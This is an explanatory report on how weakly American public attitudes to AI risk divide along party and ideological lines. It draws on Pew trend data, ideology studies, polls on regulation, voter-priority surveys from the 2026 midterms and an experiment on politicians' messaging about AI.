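# Why public attitudes to AI risk are only weakly divided between left and right

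## What would it mean for views on AI risk to follow left and right?

Public attitudes to AI risk include how much AI worries people, what they expect it to do to jobs and daily life, how fast they want companies to develop it, whether they want government to regulate it, and whether they think it could cause a catastrophe. In the United States, where most of the research comes from, these attitudes have been only weakly related to whether a person is on the left or the right.

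On most contested American issues, people's politics are a good guide to their opinions. *Peak Polarization?* (Abramowitz, 2021) correlated how liberal or conservative people called themselves with their views on policy, using the 2020 wave of the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. The correlations ran from .49 for gun control to .72 for social welfare, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Views on AI risk were not tied to ideology this closely before 2026, when some polls began to find wider divisions over regulation and the pace of development.

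### Ideology and party

Left-right ideology is where a person stands on a scale from left (liberal, in American usage) to right (conservative), while party identification is the party they feel attached to. Pollsters ask about the two separately. The polling company Gallup asks people whether they identify as a Republican, a Democrat or an independent, and then to describe their views on a scale from very liberal to very conservative. In 2025, according to Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents*, 59% of Democrats called themselves liberal, 32% moderate and 8% conservative. Republicans were more uniform, at 77% conservative, 20% moderate and 2% liberal.

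Finer scales give much the same picture. Borelli (2026), in *How Republicans and Democrats see their own ideology*, reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,103 adults placed themselves on a scale from 0 (very liberal) to 10 (very conservative). About 60% of Democrats chose a point left of centre, a quarter chose the midpoint and about one in eight chose a point to the right. Among Republicans, 73% chose a point right of centre. Both groups include "leaners", people who call themselves independent but feel closer to one party. Gallup found that 27% of adults identified with each party in 2025, but including leaners raised the shares to 47% for Democrats and 42% for Republicans.

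Ideology can also be defined in more than one way. In *Ideology in America*, Ellis and Stimson distinguish symbolic ideology, the label a person accepts, from operational ideology, the policies that person wants. Many Americans call themselves conservative but favour liberal policies. A study could therefore find no link between AI worries and the label even if those worries are linked to policy views.

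Most American polls on AI report results only by party, so the usual evidence is a party gap, the percentage of Democrats giving an answer minus the percentage of Republicans giving it. This gap will often understate the difference between liberals and conservatives, because each party contains a mix of ideologies. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of liberals, 60% of moderates and 50% of conservatives want AI slowed down, whatever their party. With Gallup's mix of ideologies inside each party, that 20-point difference between liberals and conservatives becomes a party gap of about 13 points. If people at both ends of the scale worried more than people in the middle, the party gap could be close to zero. The party gap can also overstate the ideological difference, since partisans may follow their own leaders on a question that has little to do with liberal or conservative principle.

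The size of a partisan gap also depends on who counts as a Democrat or a Republican. Fiorina's *The Political Parties Have Sorted* shows that in 2012 strong partisans were about 40 points apart on whether abortion should always be a matter of personal choice, while weak partisans were about 20 points apart. A poll that leaves out people with weak party ties will tend to find a bigger gap on any issue the parties fight over.

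### Sorting, polarization and salience

Views on AI would follow left and right if they sorted, meaning that they came to line up with party or ideology. Sorting is different from polarization, in which opinions move towards opposite extremes. Either can happen without the other, though people often call sorting polarization.

Fiorina separates sorting from polarization with an example of 300 voters. At the start, the Democrats have 70 liberals and 30 conservatives, the Republicans have 30 liberals and 70 conservatives, and 100 moderates are independents. If the conservative Democrats and liberal Republicans switch parties, the electorate sorts without polarizing, because each party becomes ideologically uniform while the country keeps the same number of liberals, moderates and conservatives. If instead half the moderates become liberals and half become conservatives, and they join the parties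 in proportions that keep each party's minority at 30%, the country polarizes without sorting further. Party then predicts a person's ideology no better than it did among the original partisans.

Levendusky, in *The Partisan Sort*, argues that ordinary Americans since the 1970s have mostly sorted, meaning that their party and their political views have come to match, and that only a small minority have become more extreme. Fiorina reads the evidence the same way, and adds that politicians and activists sort first and the attentive public later. Democrats and Republicans in the public did not begin to separate on abortion until nearly two decades after the Supreme Court's 1973 ruling in *Roe v. Wade*.

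A weak link between party and views on AI does not show that Americans agree about AI. They could be evenly and bitterly divided over whether to halt AI development, and the party gap would still be zero if supporters of a halt made up the same share of each party.

Salience is a separate question. It means how much an issue matters to people when they think about politics or vote. In 2012, 22% of strong Republicans said abortion should always be a woman's personal choice, contradicting their party's platform. Fiorina argues that they stayed Republican partly because most people rank abortion much lower than activists do. Similarly, a voter can think AI is dangerous, say so to a pollster, and still choose a candidate based on grocery prices.

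### Why should an opinion line up at all?

*The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) gives reason to think that issues ordinarily don't divide left and right until someone has packaged them with other issues. Converse's central term is "constraint", which means how well one could predict a person's other attitudes from one that is already known. For example, one might guess that someone who opposes expanding Social Security also opposes federal aid to education and steeply progressive taxes.

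Guessing someone's position on an issue from their party or their position on another issue works fairly well for politicians, but it mostly failed for the public of the 1950s. Converse compared candidates for Congress in 1958 with a national sample of voters on similar questions about jobs, schools, housing, racial discrimination in employment and foreign policy. The average association between an issue position and party preference was .39 for the candidates and .11 for the public. The average association between positions on two domestic issues was .53 for the candidates and .23 for the public. One man interviewed called himself a strong Socialist because he thought Socialists stood for the working man, yet he felt strongly that private business should run electric power and housing.

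On this account, logic does little to bind opinions together, and the main source of constraint is social. A few people assemble ideas into packages, and others learn from them "what goes with what", often without learning why. The packages can change. Converse notes that the American temperance movement seemed a natural ally of the small-town Republican right by the 1960s, but had important allies on the urban left some eighty years earlier. Levendusky (2010), in *Clearer Cues, More Consistent Voters*, distinguishes consistency, which means holding positions that match one's party's, from constraint, which also requires understanding how those positions connect. Polls on AI can at best detect consistency.

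Abramowitz thinks Converse's picture of a largely non-ideological public in the 1950s is mostly out of date. The correlation between party and ideological label rose from .36 in 1984 to .68 in 2020, and people's views on welfare, race, guns, immigration and climate are now correlated with one another. Kinder and Kalmoe argue in *Neither Liberal nor Conservative* that most Americans are still nearly as non-ideological as Converse found them. Baldassarri and Gelman (2008) fall in between, and their result may be the most useful here. They found that correlations between issues and party had grown more than twice as fast as correlations between issues. People had re-sorted themselves between the parties more than they had made their opinions consistent with one another. Even politicians may be less systematic than they look. Coppock and Green (2022) did not find that changing one opinion shifts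 related ones, even among elites, and they suggest that elites hold matching opinions partly because others scold them for inconsistency.

Abramowitz defines the liberal side of an issue as the one most Democratic leaders take and the conservative side as the one most Republican leaders take. He leaves out issues on which the parties did not clearly differ, such as tariffs and trade agreements. His high correlations therefore describe issues that already divided the parties, which makes them a demanding standard for a new issue such as AI. If Converse is even half right, the correlations for a new issue should start out near zero.

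### What the surveys ask about AI

Researchers use "AI risk" for several distinct attitudes, and a party gap on one of them says little about the others.

The broadest questions, about general concern, ask whether people are more worried or more excited about AI. Questions about expected effects ask people to forecast what AI will do to, for instance, jobs, privacy or human relationships. Questions about pace ask whether development should slow down, and questions about regulation ask what government should do. The most extreme questions concern catastrophe. Their best-known wording comes from a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 YouGov poll in which 70% of 1,001 American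 voters agreed with the statement, and a survey the following year in which about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did.

Some studies combine these attitudes into one score. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) averages agreement with four statements about job losses, loss of control over our lives, accidental military escalation and existential threat. Its 1,800 American respondents averaged 5.15 out of 7. They also placed themselves on a seven-point left-right scale, making this one of the studies that record ideology itself. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association* (2026) argues that population averages can conceal groups who combine these worries in quite different ways.

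Views on regulation, above all, need to be considered separately from worry about AI. A conservative who expects AI to destroy jobs may still distrust any agency Congress would set up to deal with it, and would then count as worried on a question about risk but relaxed on one about regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of what the public wants from AI rules, therefore treats perceived risk and left-right ideology as separate predictors. Answers about regulation partly reflect the old argument about the size of government, so they probably divide left from right more than answers about worry do.

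### From a gap to a correlation

Newspapers report gaps in percentage points and political scientists report correlations. For a yes/no question put to two parties, a one-line calculation converts one into the other. The right coefficient is phi, which is the Pearson correlation applied to two variables with two values each (Warrens 2008, *On association coefficients for 2X2 tables*).

Let q be the Democrats' share of all partisans, so that 1 − q is the Republicans' share, and let p be the share of everyone who says yes. Let a be the share who are Democrats and also say yes. Ekström (2011), in *The Phi-coefficient, the Tetrachoric Correlation Coefficient, and the Pearson-Yule Debate*, gives the general formula:

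phi = (a − qp) / √(q(1 − q) × p(1 − p))

The top line compares the actual number of yes-saying Democrats with the number one would expect if party made no difference. A little algebra turns it into q(1 − q) times the party gap, with the gap written as a decimal, and so:

phi = gap × √(q(1 − q)) / √(p(1 − p))

With two parties of equal size, √(q(1 − q)) is 0.5. Gallup's 47% and 42% give 0.499, so assuming equal parties costs almost nothing. People who lean to neither party drop out of the calculation. These are constructed cases:

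| Democrats saying yes | Republicans saying yes | Gap in points | Overall yes | Phi | Party guessed correctly from the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 45% | 10 | 50% | 0.10 | 55% |
| 80% | 60% | 20 | 70% | 0.22 | 60% |
| 100% | 80% | 20 | 90% | 0.33 | 60% |
| 85% | 15% | 70 | 50% | 0.70 | 85% |

The last column is based on Converse's idea of constraint as successful prediction. If the two parties answered alike, someone who guessed "Democrat" for every yes and "Republican" for every no would be right half the time. A 10-point gap between them raises that to 55%.

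A result of 80% in one party against 60% in the other is easy to misread. Twenty points is a large gap by the standards of news reports, yet most people in both parties say yes, so knowing a stranger's party wouldn't change the best guess about their answer. A writer could accurately headline the same poll "Majorities of both parties agree" or "The parties are 20 points apart."

Near-unanimity also limits how large the gap between parties can be. If 90% of the public says yes and the parties are equal in size, the widest possible split is 100% against 80%, a gap of 20 points. At 95% overall, the maximum is 10 points. So when nearly everyone agrees that, for example, companies should test AI systems for safety, a small party gap partly reflects this limit. A question that divides the public more evenly is a better test of whether politics matters.

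Phi is not directly comparable with Abramowitz's correlations, which come from longer scales. Reducing a range of opinion to yes or no loses information and usually lowers the correlation. An alternative, the tetrachoric correlation, estimates what the relationship would be if a continuous scale underlay each answer. It can be much higher than phi. In a smallpox dataset that Ekström discusses, phi is 0.3 and the tetrachoric correlation is 0.6. By that method, 55% against 45% gives about 0.16, and 80% against 60% gives about 0.35, which is still well below the 0.49 that Abramowitz found between ideology and gun control.

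## How closely did concern about AI follow party and ideology up to the end of 2025?

Since 2021 Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses, so its results are better evidence than those from surveys that people sign up for. Its figures for Republicans and Democrats include people who lean toward each party.

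Republicans were initially more worried about AI than Democrats, but the gap had closed by mid-2025. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of opinion research, reports that 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in November 2021. In August 2023, the figures were 59% and 46% in a Pew survey of 11,201 adults, according to Mahoning Matters' *Divided Americans agree on one issue — AI — for the first time*. By June 2025, they were 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats in a survey of 5,023 adults, according to *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025).

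| Pew survey | Democrats more concerned | Republicans more concerned | Party gap | Phi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | 31% | 45% | −14 | −0.14 |
| August 2023 | 46% | 59% | −13 | −0.13 |
| June 2025 | 51% | 50% | +1 | 0.01 |

A minus sign means Republicans were more concerned, and phi here assumes parties of equal size. Tech Brew (2025), a technology news site, rounds the first two gaps to about 15 points. Even with a 15-point gap, someone who guessed people's party from their answer would have been right only about 57% of the time. Age mattered more than party. In 2023, 61% of people aged 65 and over were mostly concerned, compared with 42% of those under 30, according to Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*.

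Between 2021 and 2023, concern about AI rose by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats, so the gap between them barely changed. Most of that rise came after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The national figure was still 38% in December 2022 and reached 52% eight months later. After 2023, concern fell by 9 points among Republicans and rose by 5 among Democrats. Over the whole four years, it grew by 20 points among Democrats and 5 among Republicans.

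Sampling error on the 2025 gap is about 3 points either way, so Pew could not distinguish the gap from zero. The data up to 2025 cannot show whether the parties had settled at the same level of concern or were passing each other. The national figure, 52% in June 2026 according to Pew Research Center, is consistent with either possibility.

### The change of president

Daily survey data in *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) show the timing in more detail. Jones has surveyed 11 American adults a day since April 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, collecting 8,551 responses by the end of May 2026. Respondents rate their agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence" on a seven-point scale, scored from −3 to +3.

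Average Republican support overtook average Democratic support in December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress, and stayed higher. Support among all respondents fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days of the study to 0.46 in the last 30, but at different rates in the two parties. Jones calls this polarization, though in the terms used here it is sorting.

Jones offers some guesses about the cause. People may see more to gain from a powerful technology when their own party runs the government, Elon Musk's growing association with AI may have worried Democrats, or the commercialization of AI may have appealed to Republicans. The first guess is the easiest to check against Pew's figures, and it explains only part of them. Democratic concern rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, while a Democrat was president. And if holding power fully explained the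 pattern, the Republican lead in concern under Joe Biden should have become a Democratic lead under Donald Trump, but five months into Trump's term neither party was more concerned than the other.

The tracking study has weaknesses that Pew's doesn't. Its respondents chose to join Prolific, and only about 330 took part each month, so the monthly average for each party is rough. The study is better evidence that the parties changed places than of how far apart they are. Other differences in the data are clearer. Average support for AI was 1.34 among men and 0.67 among women. Each extra point on a 0-to-10 scale of willingness to take risks was associated with 0.2 more support for AI, a difference of about 2 points across the whole scale.

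The effect of which party holds power is much clearer when a question mentions government. In March 2025, two months after Trump took office, Pew asked 3,605 adults whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Anderson and Bishop report that 54% of Republicans did, compared with 36% of Democrats. For the European Union, the figures were 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans. Majorities of both parties distrusted China. Democrats thus trusted the EU more than their own government, at a time when they were exactly as worried about AI as Republicans were. The question probably measured what people thought of whoever was in charge, and is a poor measure of how much they feared AI.

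### Ideology beside age, gender and education

A few studies measure ideology rather than party. The best known is *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (Castelo and Ward, 2021). In its first study, 400 people recruited on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, rated from 0 to 100 how comfortable they would be relying on AI, how risky it seemed, and how socially conservative they were.

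The table gives the standardized coefficient for conservatism, holding age, gender, income and education constant. A coefficient of −0.19 means that someone one standard deviation more conservative than an otherwise similar person reported comfort 0.19 standard deviations lower. R² is the share of variation in answers that the predictors account for.

| Attitude | Coefficient for conservatism | R², conservatism alone | R², with age, gender, income and education |
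| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comfort with AI for medical diagnosis | −0.13 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Comfort with self-driving cars | −0.19 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Comfort with AI in general | −0.15 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Perceived risk in medical diagnosis | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Perceived risk of self-driving cars | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Perceived risk of AI in general | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.001 | 0.04 |

Conservatism predicted aversion to AI fairly consistently in Castelo and Ward's data, but their description of it as a strong predictor is hard to defend. Alone, it accounted for 1% to 4% of the variation in comfort with AI. By comparison, Abramowitz's correlation of .49 between ideology and views on gun control means that ideology accounted for 24% of the variation in those views. Conservatism accounted for only 0.1% of the variation in the perceived risk of AI in general, the measure closest to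 this report's subject.

Demographics didn't predict comfort with AI much better than politics did. Age, gender, income and education together explained another 4 or 5 percentage points of the variation in comfort. Only gender had a consistent effect, with women reporting about 10 points less comfort than men. Politics and demographics together left at least nine-tenths of the variation unexplained, so politics predicted little partly because comfort was hard to predict from any of the standard survey questions.

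The link between ideology and trust in AI depended on the task. In a second study, with 417 people and 27 tasks, more conservative respondents trusted AI slightly less with weighty tasks such as flying a plane or diagnosing disease (a coefficient of −0.04), but conservatism made no detectable difference for trivial ones such as recommending music. However, *Conservatives are more receptive to AI-generated recommendations than liberals, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) reports later experiments in which conservatives were more willing than liberals to accept AI's suggestions for films, music and recipes.

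In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022) found that more conservative Americans were more hesitant about using AI but also less supportive of regulating it. They surveyed 3,524 adults in May 2021, using quotas to match the population on age, gender, ethnicity and region. Conservatives favoured AI more than liberals did for predictive policing and autonomous weapons. NatCen, a British research institute, also concludes that American conservatives see AI as risky but oppose oversight. Its summary rests on this study and on Castelo and Ward, both of which used data from before ChatGPT.

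O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also found that standard political and demographic measures left most of the variation in attitudes to AI unexplained. Ideology, age, gender, race, education, income, type of job and urban residence together explained 13% of the variation in whether people expected to benefit from AI themselves, and 11% in whether they expected society to benefit. Adding four sets of values (individualism, egalitarianism, aversion to risk and scepticism about technology) raised these figures to 27% and 26%. For support for government regulation, adding both these values and expected benefits raised the share explained from 8% to 20%.

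Ideology may account for some of what those values seem to explain. The individualism scale measures, among other things, how small a role people want government to play, which is close to what Ellis and Stimson mean by operational ideology. But any such link is complicated, because individualism and egalitarianism were both associated with more support for using AI.

*Political Preferences and Support for Artificial Intelligence*, by Mansell, Beyer and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey of about 5,400 residents of Toronto, Canada, in which people further to the right were slightly more favourable to AI. A move of one standard deviation to the right was associated with 0.04 of a standard deviation more support for using AI and 0.08 more agreement that its use should be encouraged. With all the controls included, the models explained 8% of the variation in the first measure and 6% in the second.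 The respondents were volunteers and leaned heavily to the left, so the study is a poor guide even to opinion in Toronto, but the size of the effect is consistent with the American studies.

Dreksler and colleagues conclude from their wider review that political affiliation only sometimes reliably predicts views on AI. The largest difference they list comes from the Edelman Trust Barometer, a survey by a public relations firm, in which 53% of right-leaning Americans and 12% of left-leaning ones rejected a set of innovations that included AI, green energy, gene-based medicine and genetically modified food. Because the set was so broad, the result is weak evidence about AI.

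### Party and the use of AI at work

Data on the use of AI, which is different from concern about it, show how a party gap can arise with little influence from politics. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) analyses a Gallup panel of 17,369 workers aged 25 to 65, surveyed in 2024 and 2025. In every wave, a larger share of Democrats than Republicans used AI at work at least a few times a week. The shares were 13.2% and 9.6% in the second quarter of 2024, and 27.8% and 22.5% at the end of 2025.

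Over the whole period, the gap averaged 4.8 points. Controlling for education cut it to 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. In these data, 57% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans had a college degree, and graduates more often have jobs where AI is useful. When Bloom and Makridis compared people of similar background in similar occupations and industries, Democrats were 2.1 points *less* likely to be frequent users.

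Education probably doesn't explain the old party gap in concern, even though Pew found graduates more positive than other people about most uses of AI. Castelo and Ward found only a small link between conservatism and unease about AI, and it hardly changed when they added education and the other demographic variables. For comfort with self-driving cars, for example, the coefficient for conservatism went from −0.20 to −0.19.

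The same panel contains one question about risk, which asked respondents how likely technology or AI was to eliminate their own job within five years. Although the two parties used AI at different rates, 14.1% of Democrats and 13.1% of Republicans said this was somewhat or very likely, a difference well within chance.

### Regulation before 2026

Polls on regulation are less uniform. Some found gaps larger than anything in the Pew series on concern, and others found none.

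| Pollster and date | Proposal | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour | Party gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monmouth University, January 2023 | A federal agency for AI like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 55% | 36% | +19 |
| AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | Federal regulation of AI like the FDA's | 71% | 41% | +30 |
| AI Policy Institute, October 2023 | President Biden's executive order on AI | 78% | 64% | +14 |
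| UMass Amherst, April 2025 | Strict government regulation | 66% | 54% | +12 |
| University of Maryland, summer 2025 | A government test before AI makes decisions in areas such as hiring or health care | 81% | 84% | −3 |
| University of Maryland, summer 2025 | Government audits of AI already in use | 78% | 82% | −4 |
| University of Maryland, summer 2025 | A ban on deepfakes (AI-manipulated imagery) in political advertisements | 78% | 83% | −5 |
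| University of Maryland, summer 2025 | A treaty banning autonomous weapons | 77% | 75% | +2 |

The 2023 figures come from Dreksler and colleagues, the UMass Amherst figures from *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* by Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, and the Maryland figures from Government Technology's *Report Finds Bipartisan Agreement on Government AI Regulation*.

The July 2023 poll is the most revealing because it asked about both concern and regulation. Republicans were more concerned than Democrats (68% to 59%) but were 30 points less likely to want an FDA for AI. The 30-point gap gives a phi of 0.30, or about 0.46 by the tetrachoric method, which is almost as strong as the correlation Abramowitz found for gun control. Governing, a magazine about state and local government, reports that in Pew results from the following month, 39% of Republicans but only a quarter of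 Democrats worried that regulation of AI would go too far.

Eichen and colleagues describe the parties as "of one mind" in their April 2025 poll. Majorities of both parties wanted strict regulation, but the shares differed by 12 points. The pollsters add that party had no significant effect after they controlled for race, education, gender, income, age and ideology. Because the controls included ideology, the test measures the effect of party among people who are equally liberal or conservative, and can't show that politics as a whole made no difference. The parties were closer on risk itself, with 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans saying AI would threaten the future of humanity.

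The Maryland survey of 1,202 adults is the strongest evidence of real agreement on policy. In a sample of that size, a party gap has to reach about 5 points to be distinguishable from sampling error, and none of the four gaps clearly does. High overall support did not force the gaps to be small, since the parties could still have been 36 points apart with overall support at 82%.

An FDA for AI split the parties by 19 and 30 points in 2023, yet a government test for AI before use had slightly more support from Republicans than from Democrats in 2025. This is odd because the two ideas are much the same. The FDA is best known for deciding whether a drug is safe and effective before anyone can sell it. The wording may matter, since an FDA for AI suggests a new federal bureaucracy and a test suggests a safety check on a product. The party in power had also changed. A Democratic administration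 would have run the agency in 2023, and a Republican one would have run the test in 2025. The polls can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the party in power, but Pew's trust question gives reason to think the latter was sizeable.

Who paid for a poll also matters. Monmouth, UMass Amherst and Maryland are universities, while the AI Policy Institute is an advocacy group that wants stricter rules for AI. Dreksler and colleagues warn that organisations with a stake in the results may word questions to favour their position or publish only the results they like. This could well inflate support for regulation, but it does not explain well why the parties appear to agree, because the Institute's own polling shows the largest gap between them in the table.

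Question wording can produce agreement without anyone intending it. A question that names a harm and offers a remedy without mentioning its drawbacks gives people in both parties the same reason to say yes. Some surveys also brief respondents first, often with arguments on both sides. Political scientists have long suspected that many people answer by averaging whatever considerations are on their mind at the time, and a briefing brings the same considerations to everyone's mind. The answers are useful for showing what people might think after a fair hearing of the issue, but news reports tend not to mention the briefing.

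People with no opinion also shrink the measured gap between the parties. In a database of AI surveys analysed by Dreksler and colleagues, only 11% of the questions offered "I don't know" as an answer. Suppose that 40% of each party has never thought about a proposal and says yes because it sounds sensible, while 70% of the remaining Democrats and 40% of the remaining Republicans support it. The poll will then show 82% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans in favour, an 18-point gap, although the gap among people with actual views is 30 points.

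## Is AI too unimportant to voters for their politics to shape their view of it?

Party may be a poor guide to views on AI because most voters have had little reason to connect the two. People who seldom think about AI haven't learned which view of it goes with being a Democrat or a Republican, so when a pollster asks, they draw on whatever else they know about it, such as a chatbot that helped them with a letter or a news story about layoffs.

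### How attention ties an issue to a party

*The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (Zaller 1992) gives the best-known account of how this could happen. It describes opinions as forming in three steps. First, people receive a message about an issue, meaning that they come across it and understand it. Those who follow politics closely receive more messages. Second, people accept or reject the message. They can reject it for clashing with their politics only if they notice the clash, which usually takes a further piece of information, such as which party is making the argument. Third, a pollster asks them a question. People rarely have a finished opinion, so they answer from the accepted arguments that come to mind first, often the ones they met most recently.

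An example with invented numbers shows how attention to politics can divide voters by party. Suppose Democratic politicians argue for regulating AI and Republican politicians argue against it, equally often. An attentive voter hears 80% of these arguments and rejects three-quarters of those from the other party. For every 100 arguments from each side, an attentive Democrat then accepts 80 for regulation and 20 against, and an attentive Republican accepts the reverse. An inattentive voter hears only 20% of the arguments, doesn't notice who is making them and accepts them all, so accepts 20 from each side, whatever their party. If each person answers a pollster with the first argument that comes to mind, 80% of attentive Democrats and 20% of attentive Republicans will favour regulation, along with half of the inattentive voters in each party. The party gap is therefore 60 points among attentive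 voters and zero among inattentive voters.

The gap would also be zero among attentive voters if the arguments came without party labels, since nobody would know which ones to reject. So inattentive voters and silent party leaders would produce the same weak link in an ordinary poll. Telling these two causes apart requires comparing people who follow politics with people who don't. Zaller did this for the Vietnam War. In 1964, when leaders of both parties mostly backed the war, support rose with attention to politics among both liberals and conservatives. By 1970 the leaders had split, and attentive liberals and conservatives disagreed sharply about the war, while inattentive ones did not.

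### Awareness and priority

Nearly all Americans have heard something about AI, and only about one in twenty have heard nothing. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July. Of these, 1,241 took part both times, so the panel also shows how individuals' answers changed. In the first wave, 78% had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI, and in the second 76% had.

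People can hear a great deal about AI without hearing politicians argue about it, and many know less about it than their answers suggest. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked people in the United States, Germany and Italy how systems such as ChatGPT work, with a small payment for correct answers. Only 24% chose the correct option of the three offered, that the systems predict patterns, which is fewer than if everyone had guessed at random. Zaller preferred to measure attention with factual questions about politics, because people who know which party controls the House of Representatives also tend to know where the parties stand. By that standard, someone who uses a chatbot all day and ignores the news is inattentive, but the panel's question about awareness doesn't identify such people.

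Voters can be aware of an issue without making it a priority, and pollsters have measured priority in several ways. In *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), a poll for the political news outlet Puck, voters chose the biggest and second-biggest issues facing the country from a list. For Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms*, registered voters named in their own words the one issue they most wanted candidates for Congress to talk about. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff to name the three issues they thought would matter most to voters.

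| Question | Poll | AI | Leading answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biggest issue facing the country | Puck, June 2026 | 1% | Cost of living, 29% |
| Biggest or second biggest issue | Puck, June 2026 | 4% | Cost of living, 46% |
| One issue candidates should talk about | Pew Research Center, July 2026 | Under 4% | Economic issues, 29% |
| Voters' top three issues, according to congressional staff | Punchbowl News, April 2026 | 6%, with data centres | Inflation and the cost of living, 93% |

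These questions make people choose between AI and other issues. Worry about AI looks much more widespread when people rate each issue separately. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026) report in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* that 49% of adults in the same July Pew survey were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, compared with 44% who were very concerned about people being unable to find work and 56% about petrol prices.

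Election surveys have either left AI out or ranked it low. The exit poll that Edison Research ran for the television networks in 2024 offered voters five issues (democracy, the economy, abortion, immigration and foreign policy), so nobody could choose AI. By the time several states voted in November 2025, data centres (the large buildings full of computers on which AI runs) had become a local grievance. Fortune (2025) noted after those elections that no exit poll had yet shown whether people voted with data centres in mind.

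In the November 2026 midterms, about 4 in 10 voters called the economy the country's most important issue and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy, according to a poll of about 80,000 voters across all 50 states (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). That leaves about 3 in 10 for all other issues combined. Voters in NBC's exit polls were also most concerned about the economy (Knox, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*, 2026). In an AP-NORC survey shortly before the election, the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026).

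But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of midterm voters, though not the most important issue. This is consistent with the other polls, because a voter can have several major factors but only one top issue. The finding also only partly reflects views on AI, since people also object to data centres over electricity bills, water and land.

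Low priority in 2026 can't by itself explain why views on AI are so weakly divided by party, because some of the most partisan issues rank just as low. In the Puck poll, 2% of voters named abortion as the biggest or second biggest issue, and 6% named the environment and climate change. Voters seem to have divided on these issues during decades of loud argument and kept their views when the issues became lower priorities. That would mean the division depends on an issue's history of public argument rather than its current priority.

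Whether people's politics shape their view of AI would depend on how much partisan argument about it they have heard so far, regardless of how important they consider the issue this year. Partisan sorting on abortion took nearly two decades to begin, and ChatGPT had been out for only three and a half years when Puck ran its poll.

### What happens when a politician raises AI

Battiston and colleagues ran an experiment on what might happen if politicians gave AI more attention. They registered their plans in advance and surveyed 11,418 people (3,979 in the United States, 3,701 in Germany and 3,738 in Italy) between 10 October and 4 November 2024. They randomly assigned 3,304 people to a control group that read nothing. The rest read one of three short statements by a fictitious politician with no stated party.

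The optimistic politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised both to promote AI and automation and to protect workers. Readers had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing.

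Even in the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, and 45% were willing to sign one of three Change.org petitions that matched the three statements. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points compared with the control group.

| Outcome | Optimistic statement | Balanced statement | Pessimistic statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
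| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses as a concern | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign any petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Willing to sign the optimistic petition | −1.3 (not significant) | −3.4 | −0.9 (not significant) |
| Willing to sign the pessimistic petition | −2.3 | −1.4 (not significant) | +0.9 (not significant) |

The statements moved opinion in the expected direction, but two of the three made people less willing to act on it. Among people still willing to sign a petition, the optimistic and balanced statements also raised the share choosing the balanced one, by 3.9 and 6.1 points respectively. Battiston and colleagues call this a fall in polarization because fewer people backed the petitions at either extreme. Far fewer people signed than said they would. About 3% of the sample signed at Change.org, and just over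 half of them chose the balanced petition.

The effects did not differ detectably between left and right, between people who knew more and less about AI, or between countries. Only the American sample, however, shows a clear drop in willingness to sign when each country is analysed separately, of about 5 points after either the optimistic or the balanced statement. When the researchers resurveyed 2,991 of the respondents in December 2024 and January 2025, the experimental groups no longer differed in whether they wanted politicians to intervene or in which policies they preferred.

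Battiston and colleagues infer from this that politicians have good reason to hold back on AI. Talking about it makes voters more moderate and less active, so a party looking for a divisive issue should probably wait. A politician who warned about AI might also struggle to win support for a particular remedy, because the pessimistic statement made people keener on intervention in general than the optimistic statement did, but no keener on redistribution.

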